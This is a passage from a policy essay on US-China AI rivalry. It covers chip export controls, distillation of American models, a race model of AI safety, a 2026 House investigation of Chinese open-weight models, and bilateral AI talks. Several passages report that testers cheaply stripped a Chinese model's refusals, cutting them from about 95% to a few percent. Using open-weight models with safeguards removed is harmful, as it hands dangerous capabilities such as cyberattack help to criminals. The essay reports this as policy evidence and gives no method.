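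A Chinese safety result can also mean something different from an American one. Chinese companies have to follow content rules that cover politics, so a model that declines to criticise the Party may pass a Chinese safety test but be considered censored in the United States. China Media Project's *How AI Is Tested for Loyalty* (2025) found that C-Eval, a Chinese benchmark, includes questions from a compulsory university course on ideology and morals, covering subjects such as Marxism and Mao Zedong Thought. A high overall score on such a benchmark partly reflects how well the model knows Party doctrine. Someone who could read the questions would notice this quickly, but an engineer who saw only the score would have no reason to suspect it.

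## The argument for competing harder

Within days of Nvidia's record fall in January 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging Washington to tighten its controls on chips. Politicians and think tanks have since argued more broadly that the United States should compete harder. They say a country that leads in AI has time to make its systems safe before a rival catches up, and that its lead keeps dangerous abilities in fewer hands. According to Chow, some experts put the American lead at three years or more in late 2022. By the summer of 2026 it had shrunk to about half a year. Supporters of this argument say Washington can regain some of that lead by keeping advanced chips from Chinese companies, stopping distillation and promoting American open-weight models.

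### What the lead is for

Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, treated DeepSeek-V3 as part of an existing trend. The cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, so some company was bound to match year-old American models cheaply. The news was that a Chinese company did it first. Companies spend such savings on training better models, so they keep needing more chips. Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027.

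Amodei argued that if China got millions of chips, both countries would have such AI, and China might put more of its talent and money into military uses. If it didn't, only the United States and its allies would have it, and they might then use AI to build better AI and turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. He concluded that DeepSeek had made export controls more important. His argument is about power, and the essay doesn't discuss using a lead to make AI safer. Amodei also runs a company that competes with DeepSeek.

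Later supporters had other aims. In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) opposed both banning Chinese models and ignoring their risks. It wanted Washington to "go on offense against China's AI developers" to protect national security and the economy. In September, The Free Press' *How China Is Stealing America's AI* (2026) argued that Chinese models that relied on theft were threatening the earnings American companies needed to fund the next advance. Those companies were spending roughly $700 billion that year on data centres, chips and computing power.

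### The race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a mathematical model of the idea that a team with a lead can take more precautions. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

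A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

Suppose two teams both know that the leader's ability is higher by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety below s − D, so winning is worth at most s − D to it. Losing is worth s × (1 − e), the chance that the leader's AI avoids disaster (s) times the value to the follower of a rival's success (1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as s − D is no more than s × (1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is larger than 1, and the risk of disaster is 1 minus that level.

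| Lead (D) | Enmity (e) | Leader's safety (D/e) | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | 70% |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 40% |

With total enmity, halving the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the risk from 40% to 70%. This is the case for restoring the lead, but halving the enmity also brings the risk back down to 40%. The last two rows show that if Washington widens the lead by 50% in a way that also makes the two sides 50% more hostile, the risk stays the same.

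The model has a single finish line, after which only the winner's AI matters. But companies release better AI systems every few months, and a trailing company that publishes its weights could contribute to a disaster without winning. Nobody knows how to convert a six-month lead into a value of D, either.

The American side is also more than one team. In September 2026 Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models tied on the Artificial Analysis index, so neither company could relax just because Moonshot was further behind. Armstrong and colleagues found that when abilities are public, adding teams always increases the danger. If each team's ability is a random number between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, their formula gives an average risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

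They also found that information can make a race more dangerous. On the same assumptions, two teams that know neither their own ability nor each other's run an average risk of 50%, compared with 67% when both abilities are known to both teams. Taken literally, this means analysts who measure the gap between China and the United States make matters worse. That is a weak reason to stop measuring it, since developers publish their scores anyway. The model also leaves out the harm a government can do by acting on a wrong guess.

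### Whether companies spend a lead on safety

In the model, the leader uses its whole lead for safety, because a disaster would hurt it as much as anyone. Real companies use only part of their lead this way. The best example is Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026. An open-weight Chinese model became comparably good at building cyberattacks in September, according to an American developer that the House Homeland Security Committee cites without naming. The selected organisations therefore had five months to look for flaws in their own systems before criminals could download anything similar, and a two-week lead would have helped them little.

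But Anthropic did not slow its development in the meantime, and METR estimated that its models were improving faster than before. When Chinese companies fell behind schedule in November 2026, EconoTimes expected American companies to use the time to keep professional customers and develop more valuable services (*U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot*, 2026). EconoTimes is a minor outlet, but most companies would use a delay that way.

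A lead over China would make it easier for American companies to be cautious, but wouldn't require it. People who want the lead for safety reasons would therefore also need a policy such as compulsory testing before release. Without one, the companies may use the extra time to compete with each other.

### The House committees' investigation

On 20 November 2026 two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published a 50-page report on American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. They had opened the investigation in April amid concern about distillation, according to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026).

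According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), the committees collected documents, written answers and internal evaluation records from three companies: Airbnb, the food delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They heard classified briefings, consulted AI developers and security executives, and held closed meetings with federal agencies, companies and academics. They also examined whether American policy left businesses to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones.

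The table lists the five findings with some of the evidence, most of it from Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

| Finding | Some of the committees' evidence |
|---|---|
| American businesses widely use Chinese open-weight models, and much of that use is hard to track | Chinese models made up 41% of a year's downloads on the leading site for open models |
| Low cost, easy customisation and near-frontier performance drive adoption, and America has no competitive alternative | The best American open-weight model ranked tenth, behind six Chinese ones |
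| Much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, and American firms help supply training data | A joint advisory by three federal agencies; press reports that American firms sell Chinese developers about $500 million of data a year |
| China releases open weights deliberately to make other countries dependent, and has begun to charge | New licences make some large commercial users negotiate separate terms |
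| The risks are growing as the models improve | For about $4,400, testers cut the refusal rate of Z.ai's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6% |

The evidence that American companies use Chinese models widely is stronger than the evidence that they depend on them. Airbnb runs altered versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. DoorDash uses 25 families of Chinese models. It told the committees that replacing a model embedded in a larger system could take up to six months, but that it could switch models for most other uses almost immediately.

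The chairmen compare this with telecoms equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, which Congress set aside $5 billion to remove. Software is much cheaper to replace, provided that a company knows what it is running. Anysphere built its Composer 2 model on one of Moonshot's, and its customers and the public found out only when an outside developer recognised the Moonshot model.

The claim of a deliberate strategy is partly right. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". But the disagreements Kevin Xu heard on his tour suggest that companies also have their own reasons.

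The chairmen wrote that Americans can no longer assume that Chinese models stay safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Their main evidence is Z.ai's newest model, which matched Mythos Preview after five months. That lag is within the four to seven months that UK AISI had already measured. The lag had hardly changed, but the American model China was catching up to was far more dangerous than earlier ones. CNAS (2026) had argued in June that officials should judge the risk by what Chinese systems can do, not only by how far behind they are. If so, extending the lag from five months to nine would delay the danger by only four months.

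The twelve recommendations come under five headings: building an American alternative, knowing which models businesses run, sharing threat information, punishing illicit extraction, and setting lasting rules with allies. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the committees want an American open-weight programme, a standard for recording where models come from, and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. None of the headings covers how carefully American companies build their own frontier models.

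### American open-weight models

Supporters of an American alternative to cheap Chinese models have had some success. In late 2025 the start-up Arcee AI bet much of its remaining cash on a 33-day training run and produced a cheap American open-weight model, according to OODA Loop's *The Race to Build an American Alternative to Cheap AI From China*. By September 2026, a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones was advancing in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that two senior House Republicans also urged President Trump to back low-cost American models.

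Many American companies would rather have no restrictions. More than 200 AI and technology companies signed a letter in July defending open-weight models. The version published by Microsoft (2026) argues that open weights increase competition and let customers control their own data without being tied to one supplier. Sobolik, of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, complained that the signatories never mentioned China and had come to the aid of Chinese developers just as the administration was preparing to act.

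Promoting American open-weight models would reduce reliance on Chinese suppliers, but it conflicts with limiting how many people have dangerous capabilities. If stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's model costs $4,400, doing the same to an equally strong American model would probably cost about as much, and criminals could use either one. For models that can build cyberattacks, supporters of competing harder have to decide whether the supplier's nationality matters more than the number of people who have the model.

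### Chip controls

Washington moved to loosen its controls in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy H200 chips. It tightened them again in November 2026. Until then, Chinese companies could rent advanced American chips in other countries without importing any. For example, Speedmatrix reportedly ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Malaysia.

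Since 19 November, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has required exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which multiplies the speed of the chips by the length of the numbers they work with. An Nvidia H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to about 760 of them. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips that were about as fast at arithmetic, nearly three times the limit. The limit applies to the combined chips of sites that work as one, and the rule covers renting to any company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters in China, including foreign subsidiaries. Data centres that already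 provide this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

BIS also tightened licensing for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it feared that buyers there would pass them on. American companies operating in those countries are mostly exempt but must meet some reporting requirements.

A week later, The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) described the expected effects, citing unnamed people familiar with the companies. Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases and expected the gap to grow to a year or more if it lost all overseas computing power. Z.ai had hoped to release its next large model, GLM-5.5, by the end of 2026, but the rule could delay it until 2027.

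Slower releases would widen the average gap by less than one might think. Suppose each new Moonshot model matches an American one from six months earlier, and American models improve steadily. Moonshot then falls another month behind every month until its next release. Its average lag is nine months if it releases a model every six months, and twelve months if it releases one every year. Other Chinese companies could also release models in between.

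These forecasts suggest that controls on computing power hurt Chinese AI companies, though a company may blame the controls for a model that is late for other reasons. It is harder to say what DeepSeek showed about the earlier controls. Amodei argued that officials had never meant to stop China from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, and that nobody could hide the purchase of millions. He thought some of the roughly 50,000 chips that SemiAnalysis attributed to DeepSeek were lawful, some probably dated from before the rules changed, and some were probably smuggled. On this account, the controls were working and Washington was closing the loopholes.

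That defence would fit almost any Chinese success on a modest scale, so Amodei's forecasts are a better test. He wrote that several companies could make good reasoning models only because the method was new, and that this would "rapidly cease to be true" as costs rose. Eighteen months later, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba were still making them. He also expected Chinese models to fall further behind. He had put V3 seven to ten months behind comparable American models, but the usual estimate of the lag in the summer of 2026 was about six months.

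He also expected the gap in chips to grow greatly, and the evidence supports him. Epoch's estimates for Grok 4 and Kimi K2.5 indicate that Moonshot used much less computing power than xAI, and Moonshot ran short of it after releasing K3. Up to the summer of 2026, export controls had therefore limited Chinese companies' computing power much more than the quality of their best models. It is unclear how much better those models would have been without controls, and because of the H200 decision, Washington never kept one policy in place long enough to find out.

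### How much distillation explains

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, accused six Chinese companies of copying American models on an industrial scale since late 2024. CyberScoop reported that the agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. They named the models each company had targeted and described how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. KEYT reported that the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, threatened sanctions.

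Detailed lists of accounts and targets are good evidence that copying happened, but they don't show how much it helped. Just Security, a law and policy site, raises this question about the campaigns that American companies disclosed in February. Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges by three Chinese companies. Assuming 1,000 tokens per exchange, that is 16 billion tokens, or about 0.1% of the text DeepSeek used to train V3, which is far too little to replace the main training.

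It could still matter a great deal in the later stages, when engineers teach a model to follow instructions or solve long problems, because those stages need much less data. V3's instruction training took under 0.2% of its chip-hours. Anthropic also counted only the accounts it found on its own service.

Chinese engineers trained R1-Zero on questions without worked solutions, which is evidence that they can also improve models without copying. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of Amodei's essay, *Dario Amodei on DeepSeek and Export Controls*, asked whether he was deliberately playing down R1-Zero. But R1-Zero began from V3, and DeepSeek's account isn't enough to establish whether V3 had learned from American models.

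The best evidence that distillation matters is a Business Times report that GLM-5.5, which has about 3 trillion parameters, was late partly because American companies got better at blocking distillation. But that came from one unnamed person, and "partly" could mean a few weeks or several months. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, based on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and said that a new design let it match models three or four times as large. If outside tests confirm this, Z.ai will have found a way to make up for some of what it lost when distillation became harder.

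Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, wrote in an April memo that distilled models "appear" to perform comparably on selected benchmarks, according to ASIS International. That fits the longer lags that outside testers find, but it weakens the claim that America has lost most of its lead. If Chinese progress is largely an appearance, the lead has shrunk less than feared, but if it is mostly real, blocking distillation will restore less of the lead. The truth is probably in between, with copying helping Chinese engineers get sooner to a point they could have reached on their own.

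Washington may also be unable to stop distillation. American companies tightened access to their models after R1, but a House investigation cited by ASIS International found that Chinese users were still getting in through proxies, resellers and foreign intermediaries. Uren (2026), in *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese laboratories much. The delay at Z.ai suggests that the companies' own defences have since hindered distillation more than official warnings have.

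### Work for specialists

Competing harder creates a good deal of investigative work, such as finding smuggled chips, working out who really owns a data centre's customers, linking fake accounts to the companies behind them and tracing state money. *China Gets Restricted AI Chips Via Smuggling, House Panel Says* (Pearson, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a House panel accused China of getting restricted chips through "sophisticated smuggling networks". The joint House report in November has one annex on Z.ai's links to the Chinese military's cyber force and another on state support for AI developers. Investigating either subject requires knowledge of how the Party and state work.

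Congress has heard from China specialists. Chan (2026), a fellow at Brookings' China centre, testified to the House Select Committee on China that Chinese policymakers want to use AI as a practical tool and do not aim to build artificial general intelligence. The race model depends on the assumption that both sides have the same goal. DeepSeek's founder does want human-level AI, so Chan's point applies to the government but not to every company. None of the committees' five findings in November addresses the distinction.

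At the same hearing, Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, hoped for "decisive congressional action" against China's "illicit campaign to acquire American AI capabilities". Tracing such a campaign takes people who know the Chinese companies, but the government has not always left this kind of work to its usual experts. BIS (2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written and directed the November chip rule, although BIS normally writes export controls.

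Companies are doing more to combat theft. OpenAI, Anthropic and a third American rival began cooperating on this in the spring of 2026, according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies. But they advertised mainly for engineers and investigators, and knowing Chinese was at most an advantage.

The chip rule may do more for demand, because a data centre operator in Singapore or Brazil now has a legal reason to find out who ultimately controls each large customer. Lawyers will do much of that work, and software can search company records in Chinese. A China specialist becomes useful when the records are incomplete or someone has hidden the owner. There is no published count of the specialists hired by exporters, law firms or the government since R1, so the increase in work is much clearer than any increase in paid jobs for them.

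## The argument for cooperating

The best Chinese models are only months behind the American ones, and anyone can download most of them. People who want Washington to cooperate with Beijing on AI and people who want it to compete harder both start from this fact. Supporters of cooperation conclude that regulating American companies alone no longer keeps dangerous capabilities out of circulation, so safety rules have to cover Chinese companies too. They add that both countries would suffer if criminals misused such models or people lost control of them, which gives each government a reason to agree on rules.

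In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark described the first half of this argument in *Import AI 465*. Most AI safety policy assumes that a few companies run the strongest models on their own servers, where they can filter requests and check who their customers are. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can do neither. Clark drew no conclusion about talks with Beijing, and Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, wants tighter chip controls.

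80,000 Hours argues for coordination on the grounds that safety is a global public good. A country that slows down to make AI safer bears the whole loss of progress but shares the benefit with everyone else, so each country does too little. Countries have overcome this problem before, when they agreed to protect the ozone layer. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, September 2026) argued for regular US-China talks on AI risk. In November the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2026) went further in the Chinese outlet Caixin, proposing that the two governments discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

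### How much time American restraint buys

In 2023 Ding estimated that Chinese AI was one and a half to two years behind American AI. If Congress had then required American companies to test every new model for three months before release, they would still have led by at least 15 months. Now that the lag is about six months, the same rule would halve their lead. A one-year American pause would have left American companies ahead in 2023, but today it would leave Chinese companies half a year ahead if they kept up their pace. If both countries followed the same rule, neither would lose its position.

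However, Chinese companies would probably slow down if American companies stopped, because they would have less to follow. American restraint still gains some time, as it did with Mythos Preview.

Even if both countries cooperated, nobody could recall weights that people have already downloaded, so a rule they adopted in 2027 would cover only later models.

### Goodwill and binding rules

In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, so cooperation can lower the risk of disaster by reducing enmity. With a lead of 0.3, halving enmity from 1 to 0.5 cuts the risk from 70% to 40%. The benefit is smaller when the lead is smaller.

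| Lead | Risk with enmity of 1 | Risk with enmity of 0.5 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 70% | 40% | 30 points |
| 0.1 | 90% | 80% | 10 points |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | None |

So friendlier relations do less good as China catches up, which counts against the view that a smaller gap makes cooperation more important. With a lead of 0.1, enmity would have to fall to about 0.17 to bring the risk down to 40%. If the teams are level, any enmity leads both to drop every precaution.

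But in the model each team chooses its own level of safety. If both teams kept to an agreed minimum safety level of 0.6, the risk would be at most 40% regardless of the size of the lead. A smaller lead therefore makes goodwill less useful and a binding rule more useful. Governments find it much harder to agree on a binding rule than to issue a friendly summit statement.

### What Chinese officials and scientists have said

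China published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers loss of control and the greater chance that someone will misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The framework is guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law.

Two months earlier, Chinese and Western scientists had met in Shanghai for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of track-two meetings. The participants, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, warned about today's systems and asked governments to require safety assurances from developers and set limits that other countries could verify. They could not commit any government or company to these measures.

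That same month the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation with headquarters in Shanghai. Hosting it would give China more say over international rules, so the proposal reflects ambition as much as concern about safety.

By September 2026, Beijing sounded keener on AI safeguards than Washington. At the White House, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control, while President Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump was reluctant because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

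Chinese officials don't always mean the same thing by safety as American ones. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security. The state security minister, Chen Yixin, warned in September that "hostile forces" could use AI to threaten China's political and ideological security, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Chen also named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as models that make it easier to turn security flaws into weapons. Two months later the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expressed a similar fear about Chinese models, complaining of "dangerous" ones in cyberattacks.

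### What Chinese companies do

Since 2023, China has required companies to complete security assessments and register their algorithms with the government before releasing generative AI. Unlike the framework, these rules are compulsory. But they cover political content as well as danger, so a company's compliance is weak evidence of whether its model could help someone build a weapon.

Chinese researchers are doing serious safety work at places like the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Peking University. According to 80,000 Hours, these researchers publish on the risks of frontier systems and often use ideas similar to those of Western safety organisations.

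There is much better evidence that Chinese scientists worry about AI than that Chinese companies will give up a commercial advantage because of that worry. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 3.6% of the models it checked. The clearest case of a Chinese company holding back a model because of the model's capabilities is Z.ai's two-week delay in publishing GLM-5.3, but the delay was short and Z.ai set its length.

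In May 2026 Bessent said that the US and Chinese governments would set up a protocol of best practices to keep criminals and other non-state groups from exploiting the most powerful AI models. If Beijing took that aim literally, it would have to stop Moonshot and Z.ai from publishing their strongest models. Free downloads are one of the main reasons foreign businesses use those models.

### Official talks from 2024 to 2026

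| Date | Meeting | What the two sides settled |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | No joint statement |
| November 2024 | Joe Biden and Xi in Lima | People, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | The governments would hold a dialogue on AI |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | They would set up the dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
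| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | AI should stay under human control, though the two accounts differ |

The Geneva meeting was the first between the two governments specifically about AI. American officials raised China's misuse of AI, and Chinese officials objected to American restrictions.

Bessent announced the protocol on non-state groups during the Beijing summit, according to Lawder's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (2026). Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed only that the leaders had agreed to a dialogue between governments, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Specialists who discussed the summit in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were uncertain how promising the new channels were.

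Trade officials did much of the preparation for the next step. On 20 September, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, met in New York and discussed a way to communicate about AI concerns, according to eNCA's *US seeks 'AI dialogue' with China* (2026). Six days later, both governments announced the dialogue and the incident channel. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and promised another exchange by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) described it as a dialogue on artificial intelligence, with the next round in November.

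The leaders also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing crises between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, but analysts in the article valued the working groups as a way to stop problems from escalating.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). That is close to what Abiri wanted them to discuss, although exchanging methods would not require any company to use them. A week later neither government had said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

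After the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If so, they extended the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to all major military action. But the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), includes only Xi's remark that the two countries should guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, and nothing on military decisions. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

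It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. Neither the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting nor Bessent's reported remarks afterwards mention it, and on 24 November Abiri still described it as scheduled for that month. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. So far the talks have produced a principle about human control and a plan to create a way to report accidents. Neither government has agreed to limit what any company may build or publish.

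### Whether near-equals can agree

Bessent said in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the United States was ahead. If that is right, a smaller gap makes China less interested in an agreement. The record doesn't clearly support this. Chinese officials settled nothing in Geneva, when the lag was longer, but agreed to an incident channel when it was about half a year. By then, though, the models were also more dangerous and both leaders wanted to extend a trade truce, so the smaller gap may have had little to do with the agreement.

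Critics of cooperation also worry that two countries with similar models will each think they can win and refuse to make a deal. Suppose, in an invented example, that the winner of a race gets all the benefits, the loser gets nothing, and a race avoids disaster half the time. If the countries agree to share the benefits equally, they avoid disaster 75% of the time, so each can expect 0.375 of the benefits (0.5 × 0.75). A country with an even chance of winning can expect only 0.25 from racing (0.5 × 0.5), so it should agree. It should refuse only if it puts its chance of winning above 75%.

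A country with a two-year lead might reasonably be that confident. Two nearly equal countries can't both be right, but both may be that confident anyway. The trend lines from scaling01 conflict, so each government could choose the forecast that favors it. Bessent thinks that China is "probably many years behind" in making chips, and an official who believes this may rate America's chances highly even while American and Chinese models are close.

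A smaller gap therefore weakens this objection if the two governments roughly agree on who is ahead, and strengthens it if each overestimates its own position. Accurate measurements that both sides trust would make a deal more likely, although better information can increase the danger in the race model.

### Checking that the other side complies

A government that slows its own companies wants to know that the other government is doing the same. How easily it can find out depends on what the other government promised.

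| Promise | How the other side could check | Effect of strong Chinese open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before publishing them | Download the weights and repeat the tests | Easier to check |
| Keep safeguards on an online service | Send the service forbidden requests | Little effect |
| Limit the computing power used in training | Inspect data centres and count chips | Harder to check |
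| Report serious incidents | Wait for a leak or visible damage | Little effect |
| Keep people in charge of military decisions | See inside classified systems | Little effect |

A limit on training would do the most to slow the race, but recent Chinese models have made it harder to enforce. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3. The usual formula puts that training at about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (six for each of the 37 billion parameters in use and each of the 14.8 trillion tokens). At the same rate, Kimi K2.5 would have taken about five million chip-hours, or six weeks on 5,000 chips. Those chips would draw only a few megawatts, so an inspector could easily miss them among ordinary data centres. Grok 4 took about 86 times as many operations as Kimi K2.5, equivalent to roughly 100,000 such chips running for six months, which is much harder to hide.

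So inspectors would be more likely to detect an attempt to build the world's strongest model than an attempt to match one from six months earlier. An agreement that stopped the first kind of training would still slow progress at the frontier and at the companies that follow it, but it would not keep existing dangerous abilities from spreading.

Supporters of cooperation can reply that governments should begin with promises that are easy to check. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, proposed in July 2026 that American companies first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release, with legal requirements to follow. According to Clark, he saw this scheme as a starting point for shared international standards. A 30-day period looks workable, since CAISI published its GLM-5.2 results 31 days after the model came out. For open-weight models, each country could then repeat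 the other's tests without sending inspectors.

Testers can only check models they know about. A company could publish a well-tested model and keep a stronger one for its own use. American companies keep their best weights private, so China would find it harder to check them than America would find it to check Chinese companies.

### Talks as a source of advantage

Some people fear that Beijing would use safety talks to get other things it wants. A commentary published on 1 October by the state-run news site China Economic Net (2026) gives this fear some support. It proposes using the dialogue to assess risks, handle sudden incidents and agree on limits for AI, but it also condemns technology and trade barriers for raising the cost of innovation. But Washington has not loosened its chip controls in return for talks, and it tightened them three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen.

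The talks could also leak useful information. An American official who explains how to test for a dangerous ability may help a Chinese developer build it, and an alert about an accident reveals what the model could do. Such leaks matter more when the gap is small. A technique that saves a competitor two months closes a third of a six-month lead, but only a ninth of an 18-month one. Officials can reduce the danger by exchanging test results and general methods while keeping the questions private.

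Another concern is that negotiating with Beijing lends legitimacy to its government and the way it uses AI. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called China and the United States the "two leading AI powers" when he confirmed the dialogue in May. Talks might have given China that status when its models were two years behind. China now has it because of its models, and refusing to talk would not take it away.

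Concern about how Beijing uses AI doesn't depend on the gap. 80,000 Hours warns that someone who helps arrange a useful compromise may also make harmful uses of AI easier. Differences over values and the legitimate uses of technology also make it harder for the two governments to understand each other. These are reasons to limit the talks to subjects such as accidents, weapons and loss of control, where an agreement would not help Beijing watch or censor its citizens.

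### Work for specialists

Before the incident channel can work, officials have to agree on what counts as an incident. Some might count only an AI system that escapes its developers' control, while others might include a flood of political deepfakes or a company publishing a model that can build cyberattacks. Because *anquan* can mean either safety or security, a Chinese official could reasonably expect warnings about deepfakes from an American official who had only accidents in mind. Software can translate the agreement, but negotiators need someone who notices when both sides have approved the same sentence but understand it differently.

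Engineers would do most of the joint testing. The British and American institutes finished their joint tests of Kimi K3 in a week, but they are allies and already shared much of their software. American testers would need a Chinese partner, and an obvious candidate is the new association of Chinese institutions that Singer and colleagues treat as China's AI safety institute. Someone who knows those institutions would have to judge which of them can speak for the government rather than only give an opinion.

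Verifying a limit on training would also require engineers to count chips, and people to trace the owners of Chinese data centres. Track-two dialogues depend on personal contacts, which are harder to replace. The people with the best contacts in China may struggle to get security clearances, so some of those most useful in unofficial talks could not take part in official ones.

No one has published a count of jobs in any of this work, and neither government has announced a budget for the dialogue. The only estimate of how many people work on coordination with China dates from 2021. Bessent's Treasury has publicly led the talks for the American side. The work has clearly grown since May 2026, but the only documented change in American government posts is a cut in the State Department's July 2025 layoffs.

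Even a well-run channel would not create many jobs. Staffing one desk around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or about five people working 40 hours each, allowing for leave. If each shift needs two people, a Mandarin speaker who knows the Chinese companies and an engineer who can judge an alert, each government would need about ten. An agreement with inspections would need many more, but neither government has proposed one.
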